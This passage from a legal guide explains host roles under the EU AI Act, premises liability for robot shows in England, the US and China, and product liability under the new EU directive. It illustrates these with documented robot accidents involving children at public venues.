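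Another of his examples shows a weakness in the test. A hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers, and each passes its results to the next. The supplier of the first system makes it more accurate for elderly patients through a planned update. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them.

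Changes of purpose are just as hard to judge with general-purpose systems. A company that builds a recruitment filter on a general chatbot becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it does not change the chatbot. Schnurr finds it unclear whether the same applies if staff only use the chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. He also doubts that the rule suits AI agents, which may begin a high-risk activity that no one chose for them.

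When a host becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the host. Since July 2026, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, so a host planning that change should read the original provider's terms first.

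Article 25 does not apply to a robot that is high-risk only through machinery law. But from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation has its own rule on substantial modifications, including those made by digital means. If someone makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan for, and it creates a new hazard that requires certain new protective measures, that person takes on the manufacturer's duties. A rental firm could take on these duties by installing a skill that makes a robot swing its arms.

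### Does the host supply the system to others?

A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the EU market. The supply can be free if it is part of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, transferring possession can be enough, so a rental firm may be a distributor even if it never sells anything.

An importer is an EU company that is the first to supply a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. The rental firm in the running case may be the importer if it bought its robot directly from the foreign manufacturer.

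Article 24 sets out the distributor's duties, but only for high-risk systems, so a distributor of an ordinary chatbot has none of them. The distributor must check that the high-risk system has the CE mark, a declaration of conformity and instructions for use. If the distributor has reason to believe that the system breaks the rules, it must not supply the system. If the system presents a risk, the distributor must also inform the provider or importer and the authorities.

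App stores are hard to classify because they supply software to users in the course of business, which sounds like distribution, but usually describe themselves as agents or intermediaries. The Act does not change the EU's liability rules for online intermediaries. A store looks more like a distributor when it takes the customer's money and supplies the licence in its own name, as Apple does in the EU. If the developer is outside the EU, someone could even argue that the store is the importer.

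A host's role can affect whether it is subject to a ban that took effect on December 2, 2026. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the provider intended this or failed to take adequate precautions against it. It applies to first supplying such a system, putting it into service and using it, but does not mention later distribution. A store that keeps offering such an app may therefore not be breaching the ban, although the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may still require it to act.

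### Does the host use the system under its own authority?

Under the Act, a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority", a phrase the Act does not explain. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published in July 2026, give the fullest official explanation. There, authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. It does not require technical control, so a company that cannot change the system's code can still be a deployer, provided it decides what the system is for and how to use it.

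A host cannot avoid its role under the EU AI Act by disclaiming responsibility. The Commission looks at who actually makes the decisions.

According to the European Commission, a company remains the deployer if contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. But a company that commissions an advertisement, and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By analogy, an organiser that hires a robot with an operator and decides where it walks and whom it greets is probably a deployer. If the organiser only books two hours of entertainment and the rental firm brings a robot, the rental firm is more likely the deployer.

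The guidelines also cover online platforms, broadcasters and other hosting services, which are not deployers if they only disseminate or transmit AI-generated content that others created. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and help people recognise such content, but does not treat this as a duty under the Act. The law firm Covington (2026) found the same position in the May 2026 draft.

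This settles the question for a video site that carries somebody's AI-generated film, but not for a service that runs the AI system itself. A cloud supplier may operate a model on its own computers while each customer decides what to do with it. Since authority depends on decisions about use, the customer looks like the deployer, and the supplier may be a provider or distributor. The answer is less clear for a platform that lets visitors try other companies' chatbots on its website, if it picks the chatbots, writes their standing instructions and sets their limits. Such a platform makes many of the decisions that the Commission associates with authority, but the guidelines do not specify how many are enough to establish it.

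They are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) say that guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers will follow, and Schnurr reported in June that guidelines on the value chain were in preparation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them.

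### What a deployer must do

Every deployer must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty dates from February 2025, and the July amendments made clear that a deployer need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. For high-risk systems, the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page adds much more. The deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
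- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and stop using it and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities if it may present a risk even when used as instructed
- report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
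- keep automatic logs for at least six months, so far as it controls them
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace
- tell people if an Annex III system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them

A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, which could easily happen with a small foreign developer, it must follow the reporting rules written for providers. These generally require a report within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died.

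The duty to keep logs is weak in practice because many machines send their records straight to the manufacturer, leaving the host with no logs under its control to keep. The host can solve this with a contract term that requires a copy.

### Notices and labels under Article 50

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026 and does not depend on a system being high-risk. It divides four duties between providers and deployers:

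| Kind of system or content | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output so that software can detect it |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to it |
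| Deepfakes, and some texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated or altered the content |

Providers whose generative systems were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. All four duties have exceptions, such as for some police uses.

The Commission lists humanoid robots among interactive systems. A provider does not need to give notice if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. But a provider should be cautious about relying on this exception in a shopping centre, because a visitor can see that a robot is a machine and still wonder whether a person is speaking through it remotely. If children may interact with the system, the notice must be understandable to them. Covington adds that a line buried in terms and conditions would not be enough under the draft.

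Much of this work falls to the provider, so a host that uses a finished chatbot mainly needs to check that the notice is there. Its own duties begin when it uses a system that analyses visitors. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the example of a system that groups visitors by age, and says that a sign may be suitable where cameras capture faces. If a museum's guide speaks in the cloned voice of a dead painter, that may be a deepfake, which the museum would also have to disclose. For an evidently artistic work, it may do so in a way that does not spoil the effect.

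### Showing prototypes at trade fairs

Trade fairs show some products that are not yet on sale, so exhibits often have no approval. Whether the AI Act applies depends first on whether showing a system counts as "placing on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. On this point, the Commission's transparency guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, under which a manufacturer does not place a product on the market by displaying it at a trade fair or operating it there under controlled conditions. Those conditions include skilled operators and limits on contact with the public, so a robot moving through a crowd might not meet them.

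EU machinery law requires Member States to let exhibitors show machinery that does not comply, provided that a visible sign makes clear that the machinery does not comply and will not be available until it does. Adequate measures must also protect people during demonstrations. The rule appears in the Machinery Directive of 2006 and again in the regulation that replaces it in January 2027.

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve many devices that emit radio energy before anyone may market them. A company may display an unapproved device at a trade show if it posts a conspicuous notice that the FCC has not authorised the device and that nobody may sell or lease it until the FCC does. The FCC is mainly concerned with radio interference, so the notice does not cover whether a robot is safe to stand near.

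The AI Act has no equivalent to either rule. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A robot that shakes hands purely for publicity may not be undergoing a test, but if its maker records each handshake to improve the next version, the handshakes look much more like a test. The Act offers a regulated procedure for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but Schnurr sees no such procedure for other systems.

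He describes the same uncertainty online, where developers try out unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena or give selected customers a private preview. Counting every such trial as real-world testing or as placing on the market would put a heavy burden on developers, but counting none would let them avoid the Act by calling a release a test.

The missing clause matters less for physical danger, because a prototype robot is also machinery and needs the machinery sign and safety measures. It matters more for software, such as an unfinished recruitment tool on a screen, which visitors may try without being told that it has not passed an assessment. An organiser can close this gap itself by requiring a sign on every unapproved exhibit. It should also ask whether the exhibitor is only showing the product. A prototype that a shopping centre borrows for a month to entertain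 customers is in use, and a sign designed for trade fairs is unlikely to excuse that.

### Five hosts classified

The table assumes that none of the systems has an Annex III purpose.

| Host | Likely role | Main duties under the Act | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping centre that lets its hall | None | None | Choosing the robot or directing what it does would make the centre a deployer |
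| Event organiser that hires the robot | Deployer | Support for staff knowledge of AI, unless the robot is high-risk under machinery law | A robot that reads emotions would require a notice now and bring Article 26 duties from December 2027 |
| Rental firm | Provider of the voice assistant; distributor or importer of the robot | Tell people they are talking to AI; mark the generated speech | Deciding how the robot performs would make it a deployer too; a dangerous modification could give it the manufacturer's duties |
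| Museum with a talking guide | Deployer, and also provider if it had the guide built under its own name | As deployer, staff knowledge and deepfake labels; as provider, the AI notice and marking | Using a ready-made guide under the supplier's name would leave the provider's duties with the supplier |
| App store | Probably distributor | Article 24 checks, for high-risk apps only | Selling an app under its own name, or running one for its own purposes |

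In the running case, the organiser is probably the deployer, because it chose the robot and decided how to use it. It still has no duty under Article 26 to supervise the robot, keep its logs or report the child's injury, because that article does not apply whether the robot is high-risk through machinery law or not high-risk at all. The Act therefore does not require anyone in the hall to keep the child away from the robot's arm. The rental firm is the provider of the voice assistant, because it built the assistant and offers it to the public. The assistant has no safety function, so Article 50 applies to it whatever the robot's status, and someone must tell the child that the voice is artificial.

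## Injuries at venues and exhibitions

A venue's duty to keep a child out of reach of a robot's arm comes mainly from older law. In most countries, anyone who controls a place open to visitors must take reasonable care to keep them safe. Lawyers call this premises liability, and it can apply even when the host has hired another company to put on the show.

Courts developed the rules in cases about fireworks, doormen and fairground games, but robots have now injured enough spectators for the rules to be tested on robot accidents too. Most of the known accidents happened in China. According to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), the country's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025, and forecasters expect it to pass 10 billion in 2026.

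### Robot accidents at public shows

At the China Hi-Tech Fair in Shenzhen in November 2016, a robot called Little Chubby, designed to teach children English, drove into a glass wall, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. Evolver both made and exhibited the robot, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 217* lists it as developer and deployer. A witness wrote online that the robot had acted without a human command. According to the Daily Mail's *Tech-fair visitor is injured after a robot designed to teach CHILDREN* (2016), Evolver said that an employee had pressed the wrong button while the robot's obstacle avoidance was off, and that the robot kept moving for up to ten seconds. Neither report says what the fair's organisers did or who paid for the visitor's treatment.

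Video from February 9, 2025 shows a humanoid robot lunging at people behind a barrier at a Chinese festival before security staff dragged it back. Nobody was hurt. The organisers called it a "simple robot failure" and said the robot had passed its safety tests, according to the Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025). The Daily Mail and Asia Business Daily, which cites Reuters, place the incident in Tianjin, but the robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska, writing in ScienceAlert, place it in Taishan, some 1,900 kilometres further south. They also say that the manufacturer, Unitree, was demonstrating its H1 model, which a person steers with a joystick. Because reports disagree on the city, it is hard for an outsider to identify the host, let alone who decided where the barrier went.

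On March 21, 2026, a robot dancing in Shaanxi province swung its arm into a child's face. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reports that it was performing inside a cordoned area and kept dancing after handlers moved in to pull it away. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 35 kilograms. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* places the accident in a shopping mall. It remains unclear which mall it was, who owned or operated the robot, what they or the mall said afterwards, and whether anyone paid the family.

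On June 1, 2026, a robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a martial arts show at the amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden. There was no barrier, and many children were close by. The same incident database, in *Incident 1536*, lists the park as the alleged deployer and the G1 as the likely model, but says the exact cause of the kick is not established. The parents said that staff had been controlling the robot and did nothing to help them, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. The parents went to the police. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reported that the attraction drew criticism for not apologising. The boy was not seriously injured, and there is no report of any payment.

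Hosts and suppliers may also explain the same event differently. In April 2026, a robot at a sports meet at Xi'an Eurasia University pulled a student into an unplanned hug. According to Ticong (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns*, the university said that the robot had made a mistake and that the school had only borrowed it from a company founded by alumni. The company suggested that drones flying at the event had disrupted the robot's signals. The student was unhurt, but which explanation is right would matter in a lawsuit. A software fault would point to the supplier, while drone interference might point to the university, which may have had a say in whether drones flew near the robot.

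### The science museum in Xiangyang

Another accident is much better documented and closely resembles the running case. On November 12, 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. She lost four milk teeth and needed three stitches in her lip. The fullest account is 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), a report from the newsroom of the Yangtse Evening Post.

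The museum had hired a company called Anda Chuangzhan to run the whole building, and one of the company's employees was steering the robot. A museum official said the employee had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. She called the company the "first responsible" party for safety on site. She also said the robot was in rehearsal at the time, not in a scheduled public show.

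That defence is odd, since the children were standing around the robot. The girl's mother said the theme of the trip was watching it. She studied the security video and said the robot came closer, took two steps and spun round with its leg raised while her daughter stood still. She also said there was no fence, warning line or attendant. The family asked for the operator's qualifications, his training records, the robot's logs and any investigation report, but received none of them.

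The company said that the robot was a Unitree product and that its own business was building and running museums. It told reporters that "we only provide operating services", according to *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026), a report in Guangzhou's Yangcheng Evening News. The kindergarten took no clear position on whether it owed anything.

The parents put their past and future costs at more than 420,000 yuan, then lowered their demand to 150,000 yuan (a little over $20,000). At talks on August 8, 2026, the company offered 20,000 yuan on top of the medical bills. The family refused the offer, which the company called humanitarian aid rather than compensation, according to *5岁女童被机器人踢掉4颗牙、面部缝3针，家属索赔15万元* (2026), a report by the business news service Yicai (第一财经). The museum objected that much of the treatment in the parents' estimate had not happened yet and might never be needed.

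The story reached the national press in late August. By August 27 the company said it had settled with the family for a sum it would not disclose. The publicity may well have helped, because more than nine months of private talks had produced no agreement. Everyone involved was known and based in China, so the family did not face an untraceable foreign manufacturer. The museum still puts on robot shows.

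### England: choosing a competent contractor

The running case takes place in the EU, where each country has its own version of the host's duty. German courts, for example, let a business hand its safety duty to a contractor but still expect it to choose and supervise that contractor carefully. England, the United States and China take different approaches, and English courts have dealt with several cases involving events much like a robot show.

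Under the *Occupiers' Liability Act 1957* (1957), an occupier must take reasonable care to see that visitors will be reasonably safe in using the premises for the purpose of their visit, and must be prepared for children to be less careful than adults. An occupier is anyone with some degree of control over the premises, and there may be several. Deka Chambers' *Briefing PI May 2021* (2021) quotes the classic statement from *Wheat v E Lacon & Co* (1966) that each occupier owes a duty that depends on how much control it has. If several fail in their duty, each is liable to the injured visitor but may claim a contribution from the others. A shopping centre that lets its hall for a weekend but keeps its own guards at the doors is therefore probably an occupier alongside its tenant.

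Section 2(4)(b) of the Act deals with independent contractors, meaning businesses that do a job for the host without being its employees. The host is not automatically liable for a contractor's faulty work if it acted reasonably in hiring a contractor and took any steps it reasonably should have to satisfy itself "that the contractor was competent and that the work had been properly done".

Strictly speaking, this clause covers only construction, maintenance and repair, not a dancing robot. The barristers John and Mawdesley-Thomas (2021) explain in *Occupiers Liability* that the Act covers dangers arising from the state of the premises, while ordinary negligence law governs dangerous activities, such as a badly supervised firework display. A robot's high kick is an activity, so the Act may not apply to it at all. This rarely changes the outcome, because courts in negligence cases also ask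 whether the host took reasonable care, including in its choice of contractor.

Much of the argument has been about insurance. In *Gwilliam v West Hertfordshire Hospitals NHS Trust* (2002), a hospital held a summer fair with a "splat wall", where visitors bounced off a small trampoline and stuck to a wall with Velcro. The contractor set it up negligently, and Mrs Gwilliam, aged 63, was hurt. The contractor's insurance had run out four days earlier. She settled with the contractor for £5,000, then sued the hospital for the rest of her loss, arguing that it should have checked the contractor's insurance.

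She lost in the Court of Appeal. Two of the three judges thought the hospital had a duty to ask about insurance, but that it had done so and did not need to inspect the policy. The third, Lord Justice Sedley, thought it had no such duty. He distinguished protecting visitors from injury from making sure that somebody can pay them afterwards.

In *Bottomley v Todmorden Cricket Club* (2003), the Court of Appeal held a club liable because it had let a two-man stunt team put on a dangerous pyrotechnic show without taking reasonable care in choosing them. An unpaid helper suffered burns and a broken arm when the tube he was loading exploded. The team had no public liability insurance and no written safety plan. The missing insurance counted against the club largely because it was a sign that the team might not be competent.

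In *Naylor v Payling* (2004), a doorman badly injured a man while throwing him out of a nightclub. The doorman was an uninsured contractor, but the club's owner had chosen someone accredited under a scheme run by the local council and police. The Court of Appeal held that this was enough, and that a host has no separate duty to check a contractor's insurance except in special circumstances. It took a similar view in *Glaister v Appleby-in-Westmorland Town Council* (2009), after a loose horse kicked a visitor at a horse fair. The council had no duty to ensure that anyone was insured against such an accident.

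Under these cases, a host has a clear duty to check a contractor's competence and a much weaker duty to check its insurance. If the work is extremely hazardous, the host also answers for the contractor's negligence, however carefully it chose the contractor. But in *Biffa Waste Services v Maschinenfabrik Ernst Hese* (2008), the Court of Appeal confined this liability to work that is exceptionally dangerous whatever precautions people take. Keeping people a few metres away makes most robots fairly harmless, so it is unlikely to apply to them.

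If the running case happened in England, the organiser would have to show what it asked the rental firm before booking. It would help if the organiser had asked about the operator's training and the robot's previous shows, and if it had a written risk assessment. These steps would not excuse it for letting children stand within reach of the arm, because that would be its own carelessness, even if someone else was operating the robot. The shopping centre has less control and so owes less, but its legal position would be worse if its guards had watched the children crowd in and done nothing.

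### The United States: when the contractor rule gives way

American premises law varies by state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary. Under § 343, the "possessor" of land, roughly the person in control of it, must protect business visitors from a dangerous condition if it knows of the danger or would find it with reasonable care, and if it should expect that visitors will not notice the danger or protect themselves. Under § 344, a business open to the public must also take reasonable care to discover whether other people are doing harmful things there, or are likely to, and to warn or protect its visitors.

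A robot standing in a corridor looks like a condition of the premises, but its operator is a third person whose acts can do harm, so it is unclear which rule applies. A court may not need to choose, because § 415 fits a hired robot show well. It requires a possessor who opens land to the public to use reasonable care to protect visitors from unreasonably dangerous activities by its contractors and concessionaires.

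An early dispute arose at the Stanford Shopping Center in California in July 2016, after an accident involving a 300-pound (about 136-kilogram) security robot and a 16-month-old boy. According to Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, the parents said the robot hit his head, knocked him down and ran over him. Its manufacturer, Knightscope, apologised but said the robot's cameras showed the child running towards the machine, which veered away and stopped, and that he then ran into it. KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident* reports that the centre took its robots out of use. Much of the evidence came from the robot and was held by Knightscope, which had an interest in the outcome.

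Whichever account is right, the accident put the centre on notice. If a similar robot had hit another child a month later, the centre could hardly have argued that it had no reason to expect the second accident.

American law starts from the rule that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for the contractor's negligence. The *Restatement* then lists so many exceptions that the rule is weaker than it looks. Three of them matter to a host:

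- Under § 411, it is liable for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care in choosing a competent contractor, if the work is risky when done badly.
- Under § 414, a host that keeps control over part of the work must use that control carefully.
- Under § 416, if the work carries a special risk that calls for special precautions, the host may be liable when the contractor carelessly leaves them out, even if the contract required them.

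The last of these poses the greatest legal risk to a host that has done its paperwork. A family's lawyer would probably argue that martial arts by a 35-kilogram machine in front of children is this sort of work. The defence would reply that any moving equipment needs some care and that the risk here was ordinary.

Under the official comments on § 411, much as in *Naylor*, hiring a competent contractor that has no money is not negligent in itself. New Jersey's Supreme Court came closer to *Bottomley* in *Puckrein v. ATI Transport* (2006). A waste company had hired a haulier whose truck had no valid insurance or registration, and the truck's brakes failed, killing two people. The court held that the company had to take reasonable care to find out whether the haulier could legally use the roads. Insurance mattered because the law required it. A host could be in a similar position if a city required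 insurance for robot shows.

In the running case, liability under § 414 would depend on what happened in the minutes before the accident. If the organiser's floor manager waved the robot closer to the children for a better photograph, the organiser was using its control and had to do so carefully. The shopping centre's best argument would be that it had handed over the hall and was no longer the possessor, but that argument would be much weaker if its own staff were managing the crowd.

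### China: a safety duty and supplementary liability

Article 1198 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, applies to those who operate or manage business premises and other public places, such as shopping malls, and to the organisers of mass events. They are liable if they fail in their duty to keep people safe and someone suffers harm. If a third party caused the harm, the third party is liable, and a host that failed in its duty bears a corresponding "supplementary" liability. The host can then recover what it paid from the third party.

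Supplementary liability means the third party pays first. The host covers only what the family cannot get from the third party, and only up to a share that reflects the host's own fault. Suppose a Chinese court in the running case held the rental firm liable for the full €400,000, but the firm could pay only €100,000. If the court set the organiser's supplementary liability at 30 per cent of the damages, the organiser would pay €120,000. The family would receive €220,000 in total, €180,000 less than the damages awarded. Under the joint liability described earlier, the family could have collected the full €400,000 from the organiser.

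The host would therefore like the contractor to count as a "third party". The rule best suits cases like a stranger starting a fight in a mall, and it fits less well when the host is paying a company to run the host's own attraction. The family could also argue that a missing barrier is the host's own failure, which would make the host liable under the first part of the article without waiting to see what the contractor can pay.

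Under Article 1193 of the Code, someone who orders work is not liable for harm the contractor does to others, unless they were at fault in the order, the instructions or the choice of contractor. Under Article 1191, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause in the course of their work. Fa Liangrui, a lawyer whom 紫牛新闻 asked about the Xiangyang accident, thought Anda Chuangzhan was in principle liable for its operator's mistake. Fa also thought the museum still had a safety duty even though it had outsourced its operations, and might be liable too if it was at fault in its supervision, risk control or protective measures on site.

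The museum was right that its contractor was liable first, but that would not have ended a claim against the museum. The kindergarten might also have had to pay, because Chinese law makes a kindergarten bear supplementary liability when an outsider injures a child in its care and the kindergarten failed to look after the child properly. Because of the settlement, no court will decide how much each of them owed, and lawyers advising families in similar cases will not have a ruling from this one to guide them.

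### Where the comparison with fireworks works and where it fails

Much of the old case law carries over to robots, because the main precaution is still to keep people at a distance, which a host can do without understanding neural networks. 中国新闻周刊 reports that there was no physical barrier in Urumqi or in a Chengdu shopping mall, where a humanoid collided with an elderly spectator in February 2026. In Shaanxi there was a cordon, but it evidently did not keep the child out of reach.

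The unpredictability of AI also seems to matter less in these accidents than the headlines suggest. Evolver blamed a wrongly pressed button, the Xiangyang museum blamed its contractor's operator, and the parents in Urumqi said that staff were in control. When a robot knocked plates off a table at a hot pot restaurant in California, an employee said someone had accidentally activated a more vigorous dance mode (Ngo, 2026, *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*). A host can foresee that someone will eventually make a mistake like this.

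A host can also be liable without foreseeing exactly how an accident will happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough. This fits Thompson's view of ignorance, and an organiser could not escape liability just because a particular swing was unexpected.

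The likely severity of the injury also matters. In *Perry v Harris* (2008), a mother who had hired a bouncy castle for a party had her back turned when an older boy's somersault seriously injured an 11-year-old. The Court of Appeal held that she did not have to watch the children continuously, because a reasonable parent would not have foreseen serious injury. An organiser whose robot performs spinning kicks at the height of a child's face would find it hard to argue that serious injury was unforeseeable.

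The comparison is weaker when the robot can leave its place. The organiser of a firework display can work out where the debris is likely to fall, but the Chengdu robot moved off its planned path towards the audience, and a rope just beyond its reach would not have stopped it. Gao Huan, a robotics researcher whom Ticong quotes on the Xi'an incident, thought the more important question was why the robot could still touch someone after it had begun to behave abnormally. The answer depends on emergency stops and solid barriers, which a host can ask about without predicting the fault. Keeping visitors further away does not help if the danger lies in what a machine tells them, such as bad medical advice from an AI museum guide.

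Updates are a bigger problem. A robot may receive new software overnight, so that a host has tested one version and shows another. A firework does not change between the safety check and the display, and a bouncy castle's attendants can at least feel the wind that endangers it. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, add that when different companies build a robot's parts, a failure in one part can spread to the others. Under English law, the question is whether the host took reasonable steps to check both the contractor and the finished work, but a robot that still receives updates is never quite finished.

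The host also lacks the expertise to spot the hazard, and older cases suggest that this could help it in court. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), a lift fell after a specialist firm had repaired it badly. The landlord was not liable, because he could not be expected to check an engineer's work. But in *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a school was liable when a pupil slipped on an icy step that a cleaner had left dangerous, since anyone can see whether a step is icy. Similarly, a host probably can't be expected to check a robot's software, but it can see how close the robot is to the front row.

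The landlord in *Haseldine* could rely on his engineers because lift repair was an established trade. In other trades, a host has something simple to check. Consumer fireworks in Europe fall into categories with minimum safety distances, such as 8 metres for one common garden type. British bouncy castles can carry a numbered tag from an inspection scheme, and the nightclub owner in *Naylor* could check the council's register of doormen.

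Robot operators have nothing as well established. A Chinese amusement park manager, whom 中国新闻周刊 calls by the pseudonym Huang Nan, said that nobody knows how far away children should stand or whether an operator needs a licence. The price of one leading manufacturer's humanoid had fallen to 99,000 yuan by 2025, and in his experience anyone who could afford a robot could go into the business.

At least where children are watching, a host that cannot tell whether the operator is competent has a reason to insist on more distance from the audience, or on a routine without kicks. *Bottomley* suggests this approach, which is better than concluding, as a court could, that a host with nothing to check did all it could by hiring a firm that seemed respectable.

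Huang's park already takes such precautions. It has four regular operators and puts a safety attendant beside the operator at every show. It bans large, fast movements while the robot is interacting with children, and staff clear the area before any big move. A family's lawyer could cite practices like these as evidence of what counts as reasonable care, even though no official standard requires them.

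## When a host is liable for a defective product

Certain companies in a product's supply chain are strictly liable for its defects, and most hosts are not among them. But a host can become strictly liable if it imports the product, alters it, puts its own name on it or fails to identify who supplied it.

The EU's rules are in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It covers software, whether stored on a device or run in the cloud, and its preamble mentions AI systems. A company that develops an AI system is therefore a manufacturer, as is a company that makes physical goods.

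### Which products and which countries

The directive covers products placed on the EU market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The original text covered only products supplied "after 9 December", and the 1985 directive continued only for products from before that date, so neither would have covered a robot first supplied on December 9. A correction in May 2026 moved the start a day earlier.

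Which rules apply depends on when the individual unit reached the market, not when the model did. A robot that a rental firm bought in the summer of 2026 stays under the 1985 rules even if it injures someone in 2029, unless somebody has modified it so heavily that it counts as a new product. For some years hosts will have some machines under the 1985 rules and others under the new ones, so they should keep the invoices.

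The change is smaller for robots than for apps. The old directive already covered physical goods and made importers liable for them, but lawyers disputed whether it covered software. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian businesses, notes that injured people no longer bear the first €500 of property damage and can now claim for lost private data.

Directives take effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished by about August 2026. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27. Austria consulted on a draft until November 12, but on December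 4 Januschewsky could find no government bill before parliament.

A delay hurts claimants because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994). Until the new national law takes effect, a family has to sue under the old one, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. The family may also have a claim against the state for the delay.

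### The ladder in Article 8

Article 8 lists, in rough order of priority, the companies that can be liable. Those lower in the order can be liable only if the companies above them are outside the EU or nobody can identify them.

| Rung | Who is on it | When it is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops or makes the product, has it made, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it; also the maker of a defective component | Whenever the defect causes the damage |
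| Importer | Whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Authorised representative | A company in the EU with the manufacturer's written mandate for particular tasks | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service | A company that does at least two of these jobs without owning the product: storing, packing, addressing, dispatching | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU |
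| Distributor | Anyone else in the supply chain who makes the product available | If nobody can identify a company from the rungs above in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month of a request |
| Online platform | A marketplace where consumers can buy from traders | As for a distributor, but only if it gave the impression that the product came from the platform or from a trader under its control |

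The importer and the foreign manufacturer are jointly liable. In practice, the importer is often easier to sue and collect from, because it has an address and a bank account in the EU.

Fulfilment services are on the list because some foreign sellers send goods to EU customers from a rented warehouse, with no importer in between. The definition concerns the handling of parcels, so it is little help to someone harmed by downloaded software.

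### The one-month request

A distributor can usually avoid liability by identifying who made or supplied the product. The 1985 directive gave it a "reasonable time" to do this, while the new one gives it a month from the injured person's request. A family's lawyer should therefore send this request to every possible distributor soon after the accident and keep proof of the date.

The host only has to name the company one step up the chain, even if that company is just another distributor. The family then has to ask again, so a chain of three could take three months. This time does not normally count toward the three-year limit for starting a case, which runs only from when the injured person knew, or should have known, whom to sue. A separate ten-year limit runs from the day the product reached the market, regardless of what the family knew.

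Naming a manufacturer in Shenzhen or California does not satisfy the request, because the directive asks for a liable company in the EU.

Article 8 does not pass liability down the supply chain when a company cannot pay. If a distributor correctly names an importer that has gone bankrupt, the distributor owes nothing under the directive, and the family is left with losses it cannot recover. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, but they don't have to.

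A member state cannot simply make distributors strictly liable as well. In *Skov v Bilka* (2006), a dispute over eggs contaminated with salmonella, the Court of Justice held that national law could not extend a producer's strict liability to suppliers beyond the cases in the 1985 directive, but could still hold suppliers liable for their own fault. Denmark wants to use this fault-based liability. According to Reed Smith, once the injured person has proved a defect and the resulting damage, a Danish distributor would have to prove that it did not make the product dangerous. The firm expects arguments over whether this is compatible with the new directive.

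### What catches an online platform

The extra condition for platforms comes from the Digital Services Act. A platform meets it if the way it presents a product, or otherwise enables the sale, would lead an average consumer to believe that the product is provided by the platform itself or by a trader under its authority or control. A court would probably look at whose name appears next to the price, who takes the money and who handles refunds. A statement deep in the terms of use, such as Apple's statement that it is the developers' agent, would carry less weight because few customers see it before they buy.

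Even a platform that gives the wrong impression can avoid liability by answering the request within one month. Apple requires contact details from Mac App Store developers, which makes this easier, but naming a developer outside the EU would not be enough.

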